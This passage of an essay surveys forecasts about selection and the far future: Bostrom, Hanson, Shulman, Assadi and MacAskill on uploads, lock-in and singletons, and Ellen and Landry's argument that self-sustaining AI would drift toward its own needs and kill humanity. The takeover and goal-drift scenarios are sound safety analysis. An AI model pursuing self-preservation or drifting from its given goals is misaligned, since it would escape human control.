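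I know of no experiment in which AI agents inherited different motivations and then competed for many generations without people deciding which qualities should win. Researchers could start with some agents that want above all to continue and others that want something else above all, for example to write a very long history of the world. Both types would need the same abilities and enough foresight to see why survival matters. They would have to pay for their own computing, and the ways of earning money would have to change from time to time. If the history-writing agents survived as well as the others, that would be evidence against the motive claim. If they did worse whenever conditions changed, or slowly lost interest in history, the claim would have its first direct support from AI.

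The experiment would need far more than 20 agents, since chance can outweigh a modest advantage in a population that small. It would also need very good containment, since a successful run would breed agents that are good at surviving. Until somebody runs it, Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues over how close AI is to blind selection has to rely on evidence from programs without motives and agents that don't evolve new motives.

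## Will the long-term future belong to whatever spreads best?

Nobody has watched motives evolve in capable agents, so forecasts about the far future depend on reasoning about who will compete, what they will compete for and whether anyone can stop them. Writers who have tried this mostly expect unrestrained competition to favour whatever spreads best, but they disagree about how likely competition is to stay unrestrained.

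### Minds that competition might not keep

Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that we shouldn't trust evolution to keep producing minds we would value. Life's progress on Earth from microbes to people is not good evidence that progress will continue. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the only observers would still be on the other 0.1%, looking back at a record of success. And even if that success wasn't luck, the conditions behind it could change.

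His scenarios begin with uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer. In the first, uploaded people start renting modules to do mental work for them. They rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts, then a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to make personal decisions. People who insist on doing their own thinking lose ground to those who don't. The economy could end up enormously wealthy and full of structures more intricate than any brain, but none of them would be conscious, so nobody would enjoy the wealth.

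In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Love, jokes and music helped our ancestors reproduce, but they might not help an upload do the same.

Copying could make competition this severe. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, but uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could outgrow the economy. Even if they spread through space at the speed of light, the volume they reached would grow only with the cube of time. Suppose that after ten years there are 1,000 units of resources and about 1,000 minds, and the number of minds doubles every year. About a million minds would share 8,000 units by year 20, and about a billion would share 27,000 by year 30. A mind that spent anything on music might then be unable to pay for the computer it ran on.

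Play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens treat it as a sign of quality. Bostrom doubts that such displays would preserve much of value. Uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind's abilities directly, just as lenders look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as when rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of property at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

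Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and enjoyable pursuits "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Fitness-maximisers could drive these agents extinct, or reduce their share of the population while their numbers held steady. He thinks even a reduced share would be a disaster, because the maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. Most of the opportunity for such lives can therefore be lost even while the number of eudaemonic agents grows.

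All this assumes that eudaemonic lives are less competitive, and Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or reject that. Curiosity might be worth the resources it uses, and consciousness might turn out to be useful. He concludes only that we can't count on eudaemonic lives being competitive.

### Hanson on descendants and the space frontier

People now have a jumble of desires that happened to lead to children. In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson (2021) argues that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants, and will know that they do. He reasons that in varied and changing environments, an agent with that single aim can work out what to do more easily than one with many desires. He expects this change whether our descendants are biological or artificial, and whether selection acts on individuals or whole communities.

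This gives a reason for the motive claim, which Freestone's essay did not. But it is mainly an argument against short-sighted drives such as hunger or lust, since a good planner with some other long-term goal would also see that it needs successors. Hanson himself says that selected values should be roughly equivalent *in behaviour* to wanting descendants, and such a planner could behave that way.

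He also warns against mistaking the spread of one habit for evolutionary success. If someone persuades much of the world to wear purple, but the effort leaves fewer successors willing to promote it, purple will probably decline once those promoters become rare.

Hanson considered colonists racing through space in a 1998 paper. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the worry that selection would favour colonists who spent almost everything on faster colonisation, leaving little for lives worth living. Suppose two groups set out together along a line of stars spaced ten light-years apart, and each trip between stars takes 20 years. One group spends 10 years at each star building its next ships, while the other spends 12 because it uses some of its resources to live well. The faster group reaches every star first, and after 96,000 years it is 2,000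 light-years ahead. If some of its descendants cut the stop to 9 years, they will take over the frontier in turn.

This race depends on settlement happening in many short hops, with no authority able to slow the racers down. But settlement might take few hops. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a civilisation launched them all from home, the colonists' motives would have little time to evolve on the way. The result would then depend mainly on who launched first and what they wanted.

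### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman considers uploaded minds, which he calls emulations. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

The advantage comes from being able to delete workers. An emulation could save its state when it was rested and alert, and its owner could then start a fresh copy from that state for each short job and delete it afterwards. If an ordinary emulation averaged 40% of its peak productivity over a full day, including sleep, this would yield 2.5 times as much work from the same computer. A group could also try thousands of teaching methods on identical copies, keep the best-trained one and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would object to being deleted, so they couldn't compete on the same terms.

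Deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because a copy that ran for only an afternoon would have little time for experience to change what it wanted. In a war, a group like this could accept losses that would deter anyone else. If an attack would destroy an enemy but kill 90% of the attackers, self-interested minds would each face a 90% chance of death, while the superorganism could use captured hardware to replace its dead from saved copies.

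Some human minds might agree to this because they would not regard it as death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Others might believe they were dying but think the cause was worth it, as soldiers sometimes do.

Like sterile worker ants, these copies would help their lineage spread without wanting to last as individuals. They wouldn't need to value the lineage above everything else either. Shulman says many combinations of beliefs and values could produce the same willingness to die. His forecast therefore supports the claim about group behaviour, but counts against the idea that successful minds must want to preserve themselves.

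### What could prevent an evolutionary future?

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

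In principle, a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defence over attack could prevent an evolutionary future. Such a future therefore requires that all three be absent.

Human societies have grown from small bands to cities, empires and a global economy with a few superpowers, which is some evidence that a world government could form. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth remains habitable.

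A sudden acceleration in growth could also let one country conquer the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same multiple would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even that might be enough for conquest, unless its rivals had nuclear weapons.

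Cooperation without a government can also work. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside police. Countries have similarly cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements between armed rivals are harder. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of a disputed territory. That country might then use its new strength to demand the rest. Future rivals might jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other not to tamper with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard tampering could be to detect. Entrants had to write software that looked innocent but would approve fake warheads in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winner's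 program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Assadi's example of a defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, where foragers kept their way of life because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that none can affect another. Until then, people who wanted to live differently would have to keep up with their competitors, and might have to give up a great deal to do so.

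If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, the chance that they are all missing is a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

| Chance that each safeguard exists, if the earlier ones don't | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
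|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 51% |

Assadi doesn't endorse any particular estimate, and the figures leave out the possibility that people go extinct or lose control to AI first. The calculation shows that a person has to be very confident in the safeguards to dismiss the danger.

The word "inevitable" is open to challenge, because many practices last even though they seem inefficient. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer. Assadi replies that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence and can survive inefficient choices. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If growth and invention eventually stop, selection could have time to remove inefficient practices.

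### The case for lasting lock-in

MacAskill thinks the future could become predictable much sooner. People have never been able to fix the course of history because they die, their children disagree with them, and new inventions and rivals upset their plans. He compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, where the outcome is unpredictable until the ball settles.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, might let a dominant power settle the matter. MacAskill takes the following plan from work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman:

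1. Build an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it enough control over the army and police to do so.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Regularly run the original to check whether later versions still share its goals.

The last step would be like being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton today what they meant by the American constitution. Power could also last because rulers stopped ageing or chose the values of the next generation. If they chose those values, people would have no wish to rebel, so a dictator would hardly need police.

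A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might be secure for only ten years, but use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. If each later period lasts twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the periods still double but the risk stays at 10% in each, the rulers have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and their chance of lasting forever is zero.

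MacAskill thinks events this century will probably reduce our uncertainty about the value of the future, as measured by its expected variance, by about a third. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He cites centuries of religious and political purges as evidence that people would try to lock in their values. In the 13th century, for example, a crusade killed about 200,000 members of the Cathar sect in southern France, and within about a century the sect had disappeared from Europe.

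These examples are stronger evidence for the motive than for the ability. The plan requires people to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, and developers can't yet reliably tell which motives training has produced. The original AGI would also have to judge whether much more capable versions of itself had kept that goal, so building faithful successors could take a lot of time and resources.

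Lock-in might not escape the effects of selection either. Assadi notes that competition might change people's values before anyone can stop the competition. The winners could then preserve whatever had helped them win. MacAskill warns that people who become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. Their regimes could end competition while keeping the motives it had favoured.

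### Could anyone bring selection to an end?

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably control evolution. Preventing dangerous variants from arising wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as they could, so the population would contain fitness-maximisers from the start. New variants would also be hard to prevent. Software can copy itself with almost no errors, but minds change as they learn and combine their abilities in new ways.

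He would therefore change what succeeds, by taxing activities such as outsourcing one's mind and by subsidising good lives. Suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to people who care about art and friendship and grows 3% a year, while the other half belongs to fitness-maximisers and grows 5%. If the government transfers 1% of the maximisers' wealth to the others each year, both halves grow 4% and neither takes over.

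But a neighbouring country of maximisers with no such policy would still grow at 5%. The ratio of its economy to the first country's would increase 2.6-fold after a century and about 120-fold after five centuries. Bostrom thinks local protection fails because selection among countries replaces selection within them. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can keep the policy without being outgrown.

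Competition could continue inside a singleton. Hanson predicts that if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval. Unlike a breeder's animals, these people could also lobby to change the rules. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to prevent internal challenges to its constitution, perhaps by banning the most dangerous kinds of agent, but it could allow most competition. For instance, it might let robots without feelings compete to build houses, as long as they increased the resources available to beings whose lives mattered.

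Even a well-run singleton might not last. Hanson expects that a civilisation that stopped changing would risk slow decay, and it could still meet expanding aliens whose evolution it didn't control. A singleton spread across a galaxy would also have to keep distant colonies loyal. Bostrom suggests sending only colonists who want to obey its basic laws and pass on that desire, with stricter checks as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. As with MacAskill's secure regime, the risk would have to fall quickly enough to keep the total risk over all future time small.

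Enforceable agreements might achieve much the same without a world state. Shulman imagines two distrustful superorganisms that send inspection teams into each other's territory. Each team contains copies from both sides, and any member can raise the alarm. Afterwards, the inspectors return to an earlier saved state, so they can't take military secrets home. An alliance like this would have to prevent its members from cheating and include everyone who could outgrow them. Bostrom would count such an alliance as a singleton if it were stable.

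Whether ending selection would be good depends on what replaces it, because the same techniques could support a tyranny. Shulman notes that a government, democratic or dictatorial, could use billions of loyal copies to watch every citizen. Assadi adds that a global tyranny might be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to learn from.

An early lead might also be enough to protect values other than expansion. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, those who claim them first could keep them indefinitely, even against more efficient latecomers. But a race to claim them would itself select for fast expansion. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to control its colonies. An early lead protects other values best if those who hold it agree on the rules before the race begins.

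### Would AI drift towards its own needs?

Some critics think that no singleton run by AI could keep its original goals. In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen (2023) presents an argument he credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. It concerns AI that can mine materials, make its own parts and keep itself running without people. Such a system contains a changing population of components. Its actions have side effects that it can't completely predict, and some will happen to help certain components last or multiply. Those components become more common, even if nobody planned it.

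Ellen and Landry call this "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the physical material that a system is made of, and machines need different conditions from people. Making silicon chips, for example, involves melting silicon-based materials at more than 1,400°C. Ellen and Landry argue that the machines would, over time, remake Earth to meet their own needs and kill everyone on it, however kind their first goals were. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series that explains the theory, therefore concludes that the only safe option is not to build such AI.

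Will Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit. The fifth step is that an AI would need more control to preserve its goals than any system could have. Petillo doesn't try to prove this step, which he and Ellen agree is the crux. Small errors cancel out in some systems, as the random motions of gas molecules do to produce a steady pressure, but grow in others, as they do in predictions of how three bodies will orbit one another. Petillo asks which kind of system better describes an AI's effects on the whole world.

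One reply is that engineers can add safeguards until failure becomes extremely rare. If three independent checks each miss one fault in a thousand, only one fault in a billion gets past all of them. Ellen answers that this works for stable systems such as aircraft, but that an AI that keeps learning will develop faults its designers never considered. Her objection is fair and resembles Bostrom's point about minds that change as they grow.

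But imperfect control needn't fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, by responding after the temperature changes. Similarly, an AI can stay in control without foreseeing every component that begins to serve itself, as long as it keeps removing such components faster than they multiply for as long as it exists. Cancer shows that this can go wrong, but most people's bodies keep rogue cells under control for decades. Ellen and Landry make a good case that drift is a danger, but they haven't shown that control must fail.

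Another critic pointed out that norms requiring sacrifice can last for centuries. Most Hindus in India have long treated cows as sacred, even though they could raise them for meat. If people can sustain this restraint, a civilisation of AIs might leave Earth alone. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short by evolutionary standards. She added that almost all AIs would need to show restraint, because a few that broke the rule could keep growing. Protecting cows might also require less sacrifice than it seems to, and may help the poor, because a family without land can keep a cow that grazes elsewhere.

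The example shows that a useful opportunity can go unused for a very long time when a community enforces a rule against taking it. It doesn't show that AIs would keep such a rule forever, because four thousand years is less than 200 human generations, and AI could pass through that many versions much faster. But AIs that noticed rule-breakers while there were still few of them might enforce such a rule even more effectively.

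### Is success a reason to adopt a motive?

Hanson concludes that if self-perpetuating motives will win, people who want tendencies like theirs to shape the distant future must care about reproducing them. He accepts that some people might prefer to use their resources to pursue their present values, but they should then expect those values to influence a shrinking share of future behaviour. He asks whether building a useful bridge is good for civilisation if doing so leaves fewer descendants willing to build bridges.

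That is a sensible question for someone who wants more bridges in the long run, but it gives no reason to want descendants above all else. A musician who gives up music to have as many successors as possible may have millions of them, none of whom plays an instrument. If the musician wanted to keep music alive, copying the winners' motive has defeated that aim. The musician might do better to teach a few students, or to help make it possible for musicians to earn a living.

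Some people welcome the prospect of more intelligent machines replacing us. Among them are some effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress and see such machines as the next step in evolution. This view has some merit. Evolution produced people as well as viruses. Most parents would be glad if their children surpassed them, and if our successors led richer lives than ours, it might be selfish to stand in their way. The case against orthogonality even predicts that selection will favour minds that value understanding for its own sake.

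But in that argument, the value comes from the successors' lives rather than from their victory. Bostrom's unconscious outsourcers would win too, but nobody would be there to benefit. He also imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but few people would call that a good outcome. Assadi likewise treats evolutionary fitness and moral desirability as separate properties. They may often go together, but someone would have to show that in each case.

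The general objection goes back to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers often moved from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. "This motive will spread" is a prediction, and getting from there to "we should adopt this motive" requires a further premise, such as that we should always join the winning side. That premise is hard to believe, because it would have required people in the 1930s to support fascism if they expected it to win.

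All these forecasts depend on conditions that people might change, so a defender can't dismiss resistance as pointless on the grounds that the outcome is inevitable. Acting on the prediction could also help it come true. Bostrom warns that countries that expect to be outcompeted might abandon their valuable pursuits long before any rival has overtaken them. If enough countries did so, music and friendship could disappear even though no rival had outcompeted the countries that valued them.
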